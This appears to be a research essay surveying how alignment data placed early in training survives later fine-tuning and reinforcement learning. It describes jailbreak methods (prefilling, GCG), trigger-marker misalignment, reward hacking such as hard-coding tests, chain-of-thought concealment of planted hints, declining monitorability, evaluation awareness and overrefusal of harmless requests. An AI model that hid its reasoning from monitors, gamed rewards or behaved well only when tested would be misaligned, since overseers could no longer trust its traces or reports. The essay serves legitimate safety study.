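If the documents failed because the model didn't apply them to its own conduct, traces would address that problem directly, because they are in the model's own voice. Traces from agentic tasks could also include the moment when the shortcut first appears, which a news article about an AI leaves out or describes only afterwards.

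But RL would also act more directly on what a model learns from aligned traces. Knowledge from a document can remain in the model without appearing in its responses to mathematics problems, so RL on those problems would be unlikely to remove it. A habit of discussing the user's interests in every trace appears in every sampled response, where RL can strengthen or weaken it. Aligned traces might therefore have more effect on agents at the start of RL but lose more of that effect by the end. OpenAI's results with documents don't show whether the larger initial effect or the larger loss would matter more.

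No one appears to have published a later test of either documents or traces under reasoning RL at a similar scale. The thinking version of the charter experiment is from September 2026, but its RL covered only about 6,000 groups of responses on one narrow task. Baines and colleagues midtrained a base model and added the resulting change in its parameters to a public version that the developers had already finished training, rather than putting the midtrained model through a complete reasoning pipeline. The result is therefore little evidence of whether the charter would have survived the developers' own RL.

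Tice's group, Geodesic Research, is running a more relevant test. It now describes alignment pretraining as "not a one-size-fits-all solution" and is studying how to prepare models for long RL runs, which it considers a likely source of misalignment. The group is comparing mixtures of midtraining and SFT data on large open models, mainly the 120-billion-parameter Nemotron 3 Super, which it considers roughly as capable as o4-mini. The models will then go through RL on agentic tasks. One target is what Young, a researcher in the group, calls "proto-training gaming", an early form of behaving well only because training rewards it. The group expects RL to favour this tendency and is testing which kinds of earlier training can prevent it, but it has not yet reported results.

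## How the form, timing and source of the data change what lasts

The studies so far disagree partly because they put different kinds of data into different stages of training. Some newer experiments change only the form or timing of the data. In the experiment most relevant to reasoning RL, ending pretraining with half a billion tokens of safety text, rather than ordinary web text, cut the loss of refusals during GRPO by almost two thirds. The same researchers found that safety text followed by web text gave no protection against DPO, another kind of later training.

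### Verdicts between the sentences

The simplest kind of safety reasoning is a one-word judgement. *Beyond Safe Data* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) proposes Safety Reflection Pretraining, which inserts a verdict after every segment of up to 100 words in the pretraining text. A small classifier labels each segment as safe, or as unsafe with a category such as violence. An end-of-text marker follows every unsafe verdict, so the model learns to stop there. The researchers pretrained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens of educational web text with these verdicts, then ran SFT on responses that also contained verdicts.

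They tested the model with two attacks. A prefilling attack supplies the first 20 characters of a harmful answer and has the model continue. GCG automatically searches for text that an attacker can add to a request to make the model comply. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests the model complied with.

| Where the verdicts appeared | Prefilling | GCG, DirectHarm4 requests | GCG, AdvBench requests |
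|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 64.2 | 21.2 | 35.7 |
| Pretraining only | 65.5 | 22.4 | 60.2 |
| SFT only | 17.7 | 4.9 | 7.4 |
| Both | 7.5 | 2.9 | 1.6 |

These four models make up the full comparison that Anthropic's experiments lacked. The interaction I, the extra benefit of early data when alignment training follows, is 11.4 points for prefilling and 3.2 and 30.3 for the two GCG tests. All three are positive, as the third view predicts. Verdicts in pretraining gave no protection until SFT used the same format. The largest figure comes mostly from the poor AdvBench result of the model with verdicts only in pretraining, and the paper reports no repeated pretraining runs to rule out chance. SFT alone lowered the success rate of prefilling attacks by 47 points, and adding verdicts in pretraining lowered it by another 10.

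The verdicts in pretraining mattered more when an attacker fine-tuned the model on harmful examples. The model that had learned the habit only in SFT lost it quickly, while the model with verdicts in both stages complied with 7 per cent of harmful requests. But for this result, the developer had to mix about 30 of the original SFT examples into the attacker's data and open each response with the marker that introduces a verdict. Without these measures, compliance rose to 79.5 per cent after harmful fine-tuning and to 20.8 per cent after fine-tuning on ordinary school mathematics.

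A verdict judges text that the model has already written, without giving reasons or weighing interests, whereas an aligned trace reasons before the model acts. Li, Tang and colleagues also tried a richer version, which added a hint of about 15 words on how the next segment would continue. Prefilling then succeeded only 0.3 per cent of the time, but after fine-tuning on school mathematics without the developer's help, compliance rose to 33.5 per cent, more than with plain verdicts. This is only weak evidence about fuller reasoning, because the hints described how the text would continue, not why something was harmful.

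Li, Tang and colleagues ran no RL. In RL on mathematics problems, nearly every verdict the model sampled would be "safe", so it would practise writing verdicts but get almost no practice in writing the verdict that stops a harmful answer. A developer could open each response with the verdict marker during RL, as the researchers did after fine-tuning, but that would show only that the model can still give verdicts when cued, not that it gives them by default.

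### Why safe data can still produce unsafe answers

The same researchers built an artificial world, MedSafetyWorld, to test whether removing harmful text from pretraining is enough. In this world, invented drugs cause invented outcomes, some of them dangerous. Text that starts with a drug and gives its dangerous side effect counts as acceptable, because a patient might need to know it. Text that starts with a dangerous outcome and names a drug that causes it counts as harmful, because someone could use it to hurt a person.

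The models had 135 million parameters and were trained on about 2.5 billion tokens of this text. Filtering out the harmful direction didn't work well. Prefilling attacks still succeeded 30.6 per cent of the time, and harmful questions succeeded 43.2 per cent of the time after harmless fine-tuning. The model had learned that a certain drug causes heart failure, and it had learned from safe outcomes how to work backwards to a cause, so it could combine the two. Rewriting the harmful text with warnings did worse, with success rates of 43.0 and 62.0 per cent. Removing every mention of a dangerous outcome brought both rates close to zero but lowered accuracy on legitimate questions from 73.5 to 53.9 per cent.

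Filtering the harmful direction and adding verdicts gave 7.6 and 2.2 per cent, with accuracy at 75.0 per cent. The early verdicts were essential. A prefilling attack that began the answer with a false verdict of "safe" succeeded 44.2 per cent of the time against a model that had learned verdicts only in SFT, but much less often against a model that had been trained to judge text for longer.

This helps explain why cleaning the data and adding aligned reasoning can have different effects. A filter controls what the model reads, but the model can still infer conclusions that appear nowhere in the data. If it has learned a habit of checking, it can check those conclusions too. But MedSafetyWorld has only one, perfectly defined kind of harm, which makes checking far easier than in real conversations.

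### Starting early

The main earlier attempt to build safety into pretraining is *Safety Pretraining*, by Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025). They rewrote harmful web pages to explain the danger while keeping the information. One of their prompts turns a page into a conversation in which a parent explains to a child why an idea is sensitive. They turned the worst pages into requests paired with refusals, and inserted a warning tag throughout harmful text. A decoding method, SafeBeam, can then drop any continuation after which the model is likely to produce the tag.

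In their prefilling test, Li, Tang and colleagues found that the model trained on rewritten pages complied 60.9 per cent of the time, only slightly less than an ordinary model, which complied 64.2 per cent of the time. The comparison is loose, because the two models had different post-training and one was trained on six times as much text. Still, the rewritten pages contain many explanations of harm, and they did little to stop the model from continuing a harmful answer once it had begun.

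Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, varied when this data first appears. They pretrained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 600 billion tokens and introduced the safety data at the start, after 20 per cent of training or after 60 per cent. They trained a fourth model only on safe text. With ordinary decoding, the base models that got the data after 20 or 60 per cent were the safest, and the model trained only on safe text was the least safe. With SafeBeam, introducing the data at the start worked best, probably because the method needs a reliable association between the tag and harmful text.

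The results after fine-tuning on school mathematics are less clear. Sam and colleagues recommend introducing safety data at 20 to 60 per cent in their abstract, but they say the fine-tuning results favour a start at 0 or 20 per cent. An earlier start also means more safety data, so timing and amount change together. They note that more data did not consistently make the models safer, which suggests that timing itself matters. None of the models went through RL.

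All three models with safety data kept receiving it until the end of pretraining. The experiment therefore compares different starting points for that data. It can't show whether the effects of early safety data would have lasted if the developers had stopped adding it.

### What the model reads last

Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Similar Models Learn Differently*, tested exactly that. They took one partly trained copy of OLMo-2-1B, an open model with a billion parameters, after 49 billion tokens and continued its training in six separate versions. Each version read another 500 million tokens from a single source:

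- general web text
- web text from a different filter
- mathematical web pages
- synthetic educational text
- writing about how AI should behave, including material from a model spec
- safety text, made up of harmful scenarios, unsafe draft answers, and criticism or revision of those drafts

All six then had the same SFT, which included safety examples, and the same DPO on general helpfulness. After SFT, the safety version refused harmful requests no more often than the web version. During DPO, however, the web version's refusal rate fell by 32.2 percentage points and the safety version's by 24.0.

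The researchers also trained these two versions with GRPO, rewarding them for correctly finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers. Both reached about 59 per cent accuracy. The refusal rate fell by 16.9 points in the web version and 6.1 points in the safety version. A second task, Countdown, gave a similar result.

Both models had safety training and were about equally safe when RL began, a control that the GRPO experiment of Zhao and colleagues lacks. The result is direct evidence that early text can protect safe behaviour from an outcome reward that does not measure safety. The text made the refusals taught in SFT harder to lose. This combines the first view with the third, because the influence of the early data lasted but showed only in how well the later training survived RL.

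The lasting effect may have been a general readiness to refuse. The safety version also refused more harmless requests, and the two versions differed at most weakly in the harm ratings a classifier gave their responses. The RL was short and used 4,000 arithmetic problems and a KL penalty. Lu and colleagues repeated SFT and everything after it with three random seeds but seem to have trained each 500-million-token window only once.

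Comparing the sources helps in choosing a form for the data. Writing about how AI should behave gave no consistent protection, even though it contained more explicit refusals than the safety text. The safety text shows a bad answer and then criticises it, which makes it closer to an aligned trace than to a statement of principles. Baines and colleagues also found that demonstrating a rule worked better than describing it. But the safety text was closer in subject to the refusal tests, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of form.

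To test whether order matters, Lu and colleagues trained two more versions of the model on the same safety text and filtered web text, in opposite orders. Averaged over three benchmarks, the refusal rate fell 20.9 points during DPO when the safety text came last. When it came first, the rate fell 35.9 points, about as much as without any safety text, so half a billion tokens of ordinary text were enough to remove the protection.

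This counts against including traces only early in pretraining. It doesn't conflict with Tice and colleagues' finding that documents spread throughout training had a more durable effect than documents added late, because spreading them throughout also puts some at the end. On present evidence, a developer should keep including aligned data until SFT begins, whether or not it also appears earlier.

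### How much data is enough

The protection Lu and colleagues found was weaker when the model had already been pretrained on more data. The same 500 million tokens reduced the loss of refusals during DPO by 9.1 points when they amounted to 1 per cent of the earlier pretraining, by 3.0 points at 0.1 per cent, and by about 0.5 points at 0.0125 per cent. The 3.0-point reduction has a standard deviation of 4.5 points, so the true effect could easily be zero. However, a smaller window at the early checkpoint, also about 0.1 per cent of the earlier pretraining, still had a clear effect.

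OpenAI's documents were probably far below 0.1 per cent of its model's pretraining data, which might partly explain why they had so little effect on agents. But proportion can't be the whole explanation, because Zhao and colleagues got large effects from a share that was presumably also tiny. Zhao's data taught the refusals the study later measured, while Lu's text had to change how well a model retained refusals it learned elsewhere, which may take more data.

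More midtraining data can also increase misalignment. O'Brien and colleagues varied the number of tokens in documents that tied unsafe behaviour to an invented marker. After midtraining on these documents, the models went through SFT on 200,000 ordinary conversations that never mentioned the marker, then SFT on harmful advice with the marker in the prompt. When the models were tested without the marker, misalignment rates were lowest for 300 million tokens of documents, at 26 per cent on questions like those in the harmful data and 19 per cent on other tests. With 1.8 billion tokens, the rates were 38 and 26 per cent.

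The researchers suggest that models are poor at learning negated and conditional statements. Every document describes an AI that behaves badly, but only when the marker is present. With enough repetition, the model may learn the bad behaviour more strongly than the condition.

Other cues could also trigger the misbehaviour. Telling the main model it was "in quarantine mode", without using the marker, raised the rate of harmful advice from 21 to 51 per cent. When RL rewarded harmful advice together with precise formatting, misbehaviour became partly tied to the formatting instructions, so adding similar instructions to a new question could bring it back. The association from midtraining had survived ordinary SFT and still influenced what the model learned from RL, but it did not stay confined to the context the developers had chosen.

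Aligned traces have a similar problem. If they all come with one system prompt or appear in one kind of task, the model may learn to reason that way only there, and RL in other settings would neither use nor maintain the habit. Varying the prompts and tasks helps only partly. O'Brien and colleagues varied the wording of their prompts, and the boundary still leaked.

### Whose reasoning the model inherits

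A language model usually writes the traces that go into early training data, and it can pass on habits that nobody intended to teach. Forethought's *Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design*, an essay on why the behaviour of current models may persist in their successors, describes how this usually happens. A company runs a model on problems with checkable answers, keeps the traces that reach correct answers, and trains the next model on them. Those traces also show how the first model weighs its options.

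In an experiment the essay describes, researchers prompted a model to look for special-case solutions to problems. They kept only the responses that didn't use one, removed the prompt, and trained a second model on them. The second model still picked up the tendency to hack its rewards. The author thinks this was probably because the first model had still considered hacks in its reasoning, even in the responses where it didn't use them.

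This matters for how developers write aligned traces. In the date parser trace, the agent rejects the special case for the user's sake. In another trace, the agent might consider the special case for a page and drop it only because a real fix turns out to be easier. Checking the final answer couldn't distinguish the two, but the second might teach a model to look for shortcuts. The aligned trace might do so too if models absorb the temptation more readily than the reason for resisting it, as the results of O'Brien and colleagues suggest they could. However, the safety text in Lu's experiment was full of unsafe drafts, and it made refusals more durable. Openly criticising the bad option may make the difference. Comparing traces in which the agent rejects a shortcut with traces that never mention one would test this directly.

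A trait can also pass between models through text unrelated to it. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes an experiment by Cloud and colleagues (2025) in which a teacher model prompted to be obsessed with cats wrote sequences of numbers, and a student model fine-tuned on those numbers sometimes developed a preference for cats. Cloud and colleagues called this subliminal learning. Someone reading the data would find nothing to remove. The 2026 paper attributes the effect to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added parameters. If that is right, the effect is less of a concern for midtraining that updates the whole model.

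Forethought's author expects narrow, easily noticed behaviours to be simple to correct with new data, and broad attitudes to be harder to change. That would help a developer whose traces express a sound general concern for users, but it would also make a flaw in the teacher's reasoning harder to remove. Having each base model write its own traces avoids copying another model's habits. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, self-written text also held up better under SFT than text from Claude.

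In *Self-Improving Training & Thinking*, Tan, Lanchantin and colleagues at Meta (2026) use a finished model to train a new one. The finished model rewrites the continuations of unsafe passages and judges which continuation the new model should learn from. The unsafe openings are kept, so the new model learns to steer away from them. With a 1.4-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, this improved safety by 18.5 per cent relative to ordinary pretraining. A separate midtraining method inserts reasoning traces between pieces of ordinary text, then uses RL with a judge to make the traces more useful. A developer could make that judge reward honest and careful reasoning as well, which would introduce an alignment reward much earlier in training than usual, but the new model would also inherit the judge's blind spots.

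### Filters that catch the wrong text

Developers filter pretraining data for several reasons, and each kind of filter could discard aligned traces by accident. A filter that removes AI-written text would discard them because models write nearly all of them. A filter that removes discussions of dangerous AI, like Tice and colleagues' keyword filter, would discard a trace in which an agent considers deceiving its overseers and decides against it. A filter that removes harmful content would discard the trace about giving someone bruises, because explaining the refusal requires naming the injury and the crime.

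Classifiers that judge meaning make similar mistakes. Li, Tang and colleagues tested Qwen3Guard, the classifier that produced their verdicts, on a collection of safety benchmarks. It recognised 98.2 per cent of the unsafe prompts but accepted only 62.6 per cent of the safe prompts, compared with 96.4 per cent of the safe responses. A filter that judged each example by its prompt would therefore remove more than a third of such safe requests, along with any traces that show a model working out why they are harmless. These are the examples that best teach a model not to refuse too much.

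Filtering can keep out traces from older models with bad habits. A developer can filter the web text first and add the chosen traces afterwards, so that the filter doesn't remove them. Tice and colleagues note that adding alignment documents doesn't obviously require filtering the rest of the data for alignment. Filters are more likely to remove aligned traces that someone publishes online in the hope that future models will learn from them, because the publisher doesn't control the filters.

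### The experiments side by side

Only two of these studies include RL. Lu and colleagues rewarded correct arithmetic, while O'Brien and colleagues rewarded harmful advice.

| Study | Form of the early data | Stage | Amount | Later training | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Safety Pretraining* | Rewritten harmful pages, refusals, warning tags | All of pretraining | Part of 600 billion tokens | SFT | 60.9% compliance under prefilling, against 64.2% for an ordinary model |
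| Sam and colleagues | The same | From 0, 20 or 60% of pretraining to the end | Part of 600 billion tokens | SFT, then fine-tuning on mathematics | Best starting point depends on the decoding method |
| Li, Tang and colleagues, web text | Verdict after each segment | All of pretraining | 100 billion tokens of text with verdicts | SFT with verdicts | 7.5% compliance under prefilling, against 17.7% with verdicts in SFT only |
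| Li, Tang and colleagues, MedSafetyWorld | Verdict after each segment | All of pretraining | About 2.5 billion tokens | SFT with verdicts, then harmless fine-tuning | 2.2% jailbreaks, against 43.2% with filtering alone |
| Lu and colleagues | Harmful scenarios, unsafe drafts, criticism | End of pretraining | 500 million tokens | SFT, then DPO or GRPO on arithmetic | 6.1 points of refusals lost under GRPO, against 16.9 with web text |
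| O'Brien and colleagues | Documents tying unsafe behaviour to a marker | Midtraining | 300 million tokens | SFT, then SFT or GRPO towards harmful advice | Less misalignment without the marker, but similar prompts bring it back |

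## Does honest reasoning survive, or only safe answers?

Nearly all of these results measure what a model did: whether it refused, complied or chose the aligned option. There is much less evidence on whether its reasoning stays honest. Turpin, Arditi and colleagues (2025) ran the closest test in *Teaching Models to Verbalize Reward Hacking in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. They used SFT to train a model to admit when a hint had influenced its answer, then used RL to reward it for following hints. The model came to follow the hints almost every time, but it admitted this in 94 per cent of cases, up from 43 per cent before RL. The admissions therefore survived a reward that encouraged cheating. No one appears to have repeated the test with honest traces in pretraining or midtraining instead of SFT.

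### What a refusal rate leaves out

A model's refusal rate can stay the same while its reasoning changes completely. The model might at first weigh the harm and later just react to a few suspicious words, while still writing a paragraph about harm that no longer affects its decision, like the reasons the loan-approval model kept writing.

A model can also refuse more often without getting better at telling safe answers from unsafe ones. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Internalizing Safety Understanding in Large Reasoning Models via Verification*, had reasoning models answer disguised harmful requests and used a separate classifier to label each answer safe or unsafe. They asked the models to judge the same answers before and after safety training. SFT and RL with a safety reward steadily lowered attack success, but an 8-billion-parameter Llama model got steadily worse at judging the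 answers, and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model stayed close to chance. Some of these errors may be disagreements with the classifier. Still, the result qualifies Yong and Bach's finding that models go on recognising harmful requests, because a model that can do so may still fail to recognise a harmful answer.

Zhang and colleagues then trained models only to criticise their own answers, using about 6,000 safe and unsafe examples. This training made the models more resistant to unfamiliar jailbreaks and was a better starting point for safety RL than ordinary SFT. The finding agrees with the results of Lu and colleagues, whose most protective early text criticised unsafe drafts.

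### How to test a trace

The most common test of honesty uses a planted hint. An experimenter adds a hint that points to a wrong answer and checks whether the model switches to that answer. If it does, the hint influenced it, and an honest trace should mention this. For the coding agent, the hint could be a comment in the repository that lists the exact dates the hidden tests will try. Let c be the share of responses that the hint influences and v the share of those in which the trace admits it. The share of undetected cases is then

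$$u = c\,(1-v)$$

If the hint influences 40 per cent of responses and the traces show this in three quarters of those cases, 10 per cent of all responses follow the hint without the trace showing it.

A second test is to cut the trace short, edit it or stop the model from attending to one passage, then check whether the answer changes. This shows whether the words contribute to the answer, but not whether the trace is honest. A model can decide immediately to refuse and then accurately write down why. It can also depend on every step of a calculation while leaving out the hint that led it to the answer.

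Monitorability tests have another model read the trace and judge whether something improper influenced the answer. A common score multiplies the share of improperly influenced answers the monitor catches by the share of other answers it clears. A monitor that catches 80 per cent and clears 75 per cent scores 0.60, and one that flags everything scores zero.

### Hints planted at four stages of Olmo 3

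Because the Allen Institute publishes Olmo 3's intermediate checkpoints, outsiders can track how the model's honesty changes during training. In *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*, which expands on an informal forum post by Dhoot, Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026) tested four checkpoints of the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model. They chose 100 multiple-choice questions that all four could usually answer. Before each question, they inserted invented metadata containing a wrong answer and a "success rate" of 0.73. Each checkpoint answered every question 20 times, and a Gemini model judged whether the traces acknowledged the planted answer.

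| Checkpoint | Followed the hint | Concealed it, among followers | Still named the metadata, among concealers | Effect of reasoning on hint-following |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 11% | 78% | not given | −8 points |
| After SFT | 19% | 43% | 48% | −11 points |
| After DPO | 15% | 57% | 57% | +2 points |
| After RL | 10% | 51% | 76% | −13 points |

The model was most open about following the hint after SFT. In about half of the transcripts from that stage, it worked out the right answer, noted that this answer conflicted with the metadata, and openly gave the hinted answer instead. After DPO, it more often changed a constant, dropped a minus sign or reinterpreted the question to reach the hinted answer, then presented that answer as the result of its own reasoning. Reasoning before answering made the model less likely to follow the hint at every stage except DPO.

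RL did not significantly change the rate of concealment. In this model, preference tuning seems to have reduced openness more than outcome-based RL did. Lu and colleagues found a similar pattern in refusals, which fell further under DPO than under GRPO. A developer who measures honesty only just before and just after RL could miss a drop in honesty during preference tuning.

The concealment column can make the final model look worse than it is. Multiplying the concealment rate by the follow rate suggests that the share of all responses that silently followed the hint fell from about 8 per cent after SFT to 5 per cent after RL. Most of the traces classed as concealing after RL also mentioned the metadata, often citing the success rate instead of the planted answer. An observer who reads that the metadata influenced the model still learns something useful, even if the trace cites the wrong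 part of it. If only traces with no mention of the metadata counted, concealment would be roughly 22 per cent after SFT, 25 per cent after DPO and 12 per cent after RL. These calculations are rough because the published concealment rates include a correction for chance.

This small case study covers one model family and one simple kind of hint. The result for the pretrained model is unreliable because most of the apparent concealment came from rambling or empty traces. A smaller check on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, showed a similar but noisier overall pattern. As far as is known, Olmo 3's early data contained no traces meant to teach honesty, so the study shows how ordinary training affects openness but doesn't test whether honesty taught through such traces would last.

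### The effect depends on what RL trains

Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026), in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, found that RL without a reward for honesty often improves monitorability at first. They trained Qwen3-4B and a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model with GRPO for 800 steps, rewarding only correct answers and the right format. Training on mathematics raised the monitorability score by 0.11 in the first 300 steps, then lowered it by 0.04. A mixture of mathematics, code, science and instruction following raised it by 0.15 and then by another 0.09. The early gains compare the starting model with its best checkpoint in that period, so random variation probably inflates them somewhat.

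Instruction-following tasks helped most. When the researchers added 600 steps of these tasks after RL on the other subjects, the peak score rose from 0.54 to 0.64 in Qwen and from 0.42 to 0.57 in DeepSeek. A developer could therefore support honest traces by choosing suitable RL tasks, without rewarding the traces themselves. However, Xiong and colleagues attribute the gains mainly to more uniform responses and more attention to the prompt, rather than to answers that depend more on the reasoning. A model that pays more attention to the prompt may simply be more likely to mention a hint it finds there.

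*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) reports a more discouraging result. It compares ordinary RL on mathematics with a version that also trains for faithfulness. Both resulting models followed wrong hints about equally often. Ordinary RL reduced the share of hint-following traces that reflected the hint at least implicitly, while the added faithfulness training raised it to about 90 per cent.

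### When the model has to write its reasoning down

Some tasks make it hard to hide the reasoning. Dhoot and colleagues also tested eleven finished models with simple hints that stated an answer and coded hints that the model had to decode, for instance by doing arithmetic on the positions of letters in the alphabet. With the simple hints, every model followed the hint without disclosing it more often than chance, by 3 to 38 percentage points. With the coded hints, most models did so at close to the chance rate. This supports an argument by Emmons and colleagues (2025) that a model has to write out any computation it can't do internally, which lets a monitor read it. The experiment can't show whether the models were unable to decode the hints silently or just chose not to use them.

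The models also tended to write out the decoding even when they could have managed without it. That is encouraging, but because they didn't need to write it out, training that penalises doing so could stop them.

RL can make written reasoning more useful to the model. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (Dalton, 2026) tested three checkpoints of Olmo-3-7B-Instruct on addition problems with up to six digits. Each checkpoint answered after reading traces written by the others. Traces from the final RL checkpoint led to more accurate answers from all three. Blocking attention to statements about carrying a digit disturbed the later steps more after DPO and RL than after SFT. The analysis covers only traces that reached an answer, and the final model sometimes failed to stop reasoning on the longer sums.

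A model doing addition has a reason to rely on the steps it writes, because a missed carry makes the answer wrong. But an agent can cheat on the date parser by typing a special case for "30 Feb 2024" without working anything out, so the task doesn't force it to reveal its plan. The same may be true of refusals.

### Refusals that the model settles early

Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (*Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, 2026) examined four open reasoning models with roughly 7 to 20 billion parameters. They trained a simple classifier on each model's internal activity at the first token of its trace to predict whether the model would refuse. Given one response that ended in refusal and one that ended in compliance, the classifier ranked the pair correctly 84 to 95 per cent of the time. The first word itself predicted very little, so the predictive information was already in the model's internal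 state before it wrote any visible reasoning.

They also cut traces short and had the model answer eight times from the same point. If q is the share of those answers that refuse, then

$$4q(1-q)$$

measures how open the outcome still is. It is 1 when the model is equally likely to refuse or comply, and 0 when the outcome is certain. After only a fifth of the trace, the average was already below 0.2, about the level at which a model gives the same kind of answer 95 per cent of the time.

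The researchers then looked for swings within a trace from favouring refusal to favouring compliance, or the reverse, and found them in 15 to 34 per cent of traces. To test whether a swing mattered, they had the model answer 100 times from just before it and 100 times from just after. Between 71 and 92 per cent of the swings made no statistically significant difference, and about three quarters came when the outcome was already almost certain. A model might write "but this could hurt someone" when it is going to comply regardless, and that remark would look like aligned reasoning in a count of careful-sounding sentences.

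These findings don't show that the traces are dishonest. Some requests are so plainly harmful that a model doesn't need to deliberate, and a trace that explains an immediate decision can still give the real reason. A fifth of a long trace can also contain a lot of reasoning. When a swing had a significant effect, it nearly always moved the answer in the direction of the words, so traces do sometimes influence refusals. The study covers only refusal and compliance, and its results may not apply to an agent making decisions over many steps.

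Existing safety training didn't consistently make the models more deliberative. Training on a model's own traces made swings rarer, including those that affected the answer, while training on another model's traces left the number that affected the answer about the same. One method that used the model's own traces reduced Qwen3-8B's compliance with harmful requests from 86.9 to 30.9 per cent, but raised its refusals of harmless ones from 6.0 to 44.6 per cent.

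This complicates the results of Zhao and colleagues, who found that safety learned from self-written traces survived later SFT better than safety learned from Claude's. Safety learned from self-written traces might last longer partly because those traces strengthen the model's existing tendency to refuse, without making it reason more carefully. Their midtrained models did become more likely to refuse harmless requests. Cutting those models' traces short, before and after RL, would show whether the reasoning learned in midtraining affects their decisions.

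### Teaching a model to admit its shortcuts before RL

Turpin and colleagues started with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and seven kinds of hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours a certain answer. For two of these kinds, they collected responses that followed the hint without saying so. They then had Claude edit the model's ordinary reasoning on the same question so that it explicitly chose the hinted answer because of the hint. SFT on a mix of these edited traces and ordinary ones taught the model to acknowledge when a hint influenced its answer.

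They prepared a second model with traces that ignored the hints, and left a third unprepared. All three then went through GRPO on questions, nine in ten of which contained a hint suggesting a wrong answer, and were rewarded for giving that answer. The table covers the five hints missing from the SFT data.

| Preparation before RL | Admitted the influence, before → after RL | Undetected hint-following, before → after RL |
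|---|---|---|
| None | 8% → 11% | 9% → 88% |
| Trained to ignore hints | 4% → 1% | 2.5% → 99% |
| Trained to admit their influence | 43% → 94% | 6% → 6% |

After RL, all three models followed the hints at least 99 per cent of the time. Before RL, the model trained to resist the hints had looked best prepared, but RL completely removed its resistance. This is the clearest case so far of RL affecting honesty and good behaviour differently. The three final models would have looked equally bad in a test of behaviour alone, but a reader could have caught nearly all the cheating from the traces of only one.

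The reward explains why the admissions survived. A trace that stated the hint was likely to end in the hinted answer, which earned the reward, while resisting the hint directly reduced it. For the coding agent, this makes some kinds of honesty much easier to preserve than others. A trace that openly plans to hard-code the test's input can still earn full reward, but telling the user that the test still fails earns nothing. Turpin's experiment tests only the first kind of honesty, so it can't show whether the second would last.

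The admissions also became less informative. Before RL, many of them explained what the hint suggested and what the evidence favoured. Afterwards, most resembled "I notice I have a hint that the correct answer is C." Late in training, the model claimed to be influenced almost every time, whether or not it was. Balanced accuracy, which averages the share of influenced answers where the model admitted the influence and the share of uninfluenced answers where it claimed none, rose from 68 to 77 per cent and then fell to 57. If the model was still admitting about 94 per cent of real influence at that point, it was also falsely claiming influence on about four fifths of uninfluenced answers. The final 94 per cent could therefore partly reflect a stock phrase that happened to be true because the reward had led the model to follow the hint every time.

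There is some evidence that the honesty extends to hints not used in RL. In another run, three of the hints were left out of RL, but the model still became more susceptible to them. The rate of undetected hint-following was 15 per cent in the model trained to admit the hints' influence and 63 per cent in the unprepared model. However, these hints were similar to those in training, the reward hacks needed no reasoning, and the results come from a checkpoint after only 100 steps of RL. Turpin and colleagues also warn that on harder tasks, traces that discuss reward hacking could lead a model to find exploits it would otherwise miss.

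### Could aligned traces make monitoring harder?

One objection to aligned traces is that they teach a model what good reasoning should look like. Monitoring works when a model that is about to do something wrong reveals this in its trace. If a model trains on thousands of polished traces in which an assistant considers the user and chooses well, it may learn to write this way whatever it then does. The problem is worse because other models write most of these traces, and nobody knows whether the traces reflect those models' actual reasons.

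The usual reply is that pretraining applies only a next-token loss to the trace, which gives a model no reward for fooling a monitor. The clearest cases of concealment come from RL that penalised incriminating reasoning, as in OpenAI's experiment with deleted tests. In pretraining, the model learns from the trace and the action together, so it can learn that careful reasoning leads to careful conduct.

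This reply addresses deliberate pressure to deceive a monitor, but imitation can also weaken the link between a trace and an action. Training on polished traces makes incriminating sentences less likely, even if nothing penalizes them. Later RL may then make the shortcut more common without changing the polished style, because the reward depends only on the result. Whether this happens would depend on how closely the model's actions follow its traces, and Ri's results suggest that refusals often follow them only loosely.

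The content of the traces probably matters too. If every trace shows good conduct, the model never sees one that honestly reports a bad reason. Turpin's data did include such examples, which may be why the model kept admitting its shortcuts after it started taking them. A developer could add traces in which the agent hard-codes a test and says so, though O'Brien and colleagues' results suggest that the model might also learn the misconduct. A developer could instead train on documents early and avoid supervising traces, as Li and colleagues propose. No experiment here compares how these choices affect monitoring after reasoning RL.

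### Models that recognise a test

Good safety scores could also come from evaluation awareness, the ability to recognise a test. OpenAI raised this as a possible explanation for its own midtrained models' results. Suppose a model always behaves well when it recognises a test, and 70 per cent of the time otherwise. If it recognises 20 per cent of tests, it scores 76 per cent. If early data raises recognition to 60 per cent, the score rises to 88 per cent, even though the model behaves no better in ordinary use.

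RL may then preserve this ability, and a researcher could wrongly conclude that good values had persisted. The hint experiments have a similar weakness, since it is odd for a block of metadata containing the answer to appear above an exam question. Olmo's final checkpoint sometimes mentioned the planted answer and rejected it, which could reflect sound judgement or suspicion of a trap.

If a model noticed that a situation looked like a test, an honest reasoning trace would include that observation. But if the trace isn't honest, the lack of such a remark doesn't show that the model failed to notice.

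### Better behaviour and less revealing traces in GPT-6 Astra

Recent results from OpenAI show that alignment scores and monitorability can move in opposite directions in a commercial model. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published in September with GPT-6 Astra, reports that Astra is better aligned than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI credits changes at several stages, from the composition of the pretraining data to the grading of responses in RL. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as Sol.

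OpenAI also reports that Astra is less monitorable than Sol because it is better at controlling what it writes in its chain of thought and less likely to include incriminating information. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes a "substantial decrease" from the system card, OpenAI's longer technical account. OpenAI's concern about evasion rests largely on tests in which it told the model to avoid detection. But *Astra is hard to monitor*, a post on LessWrong, quotes the card as saying that monitorability also declined in the standard evaluations, which include conditions where nobody encouraged evasion. OpenAI found no evidence that the model hides messages inside ordinary-looking text.

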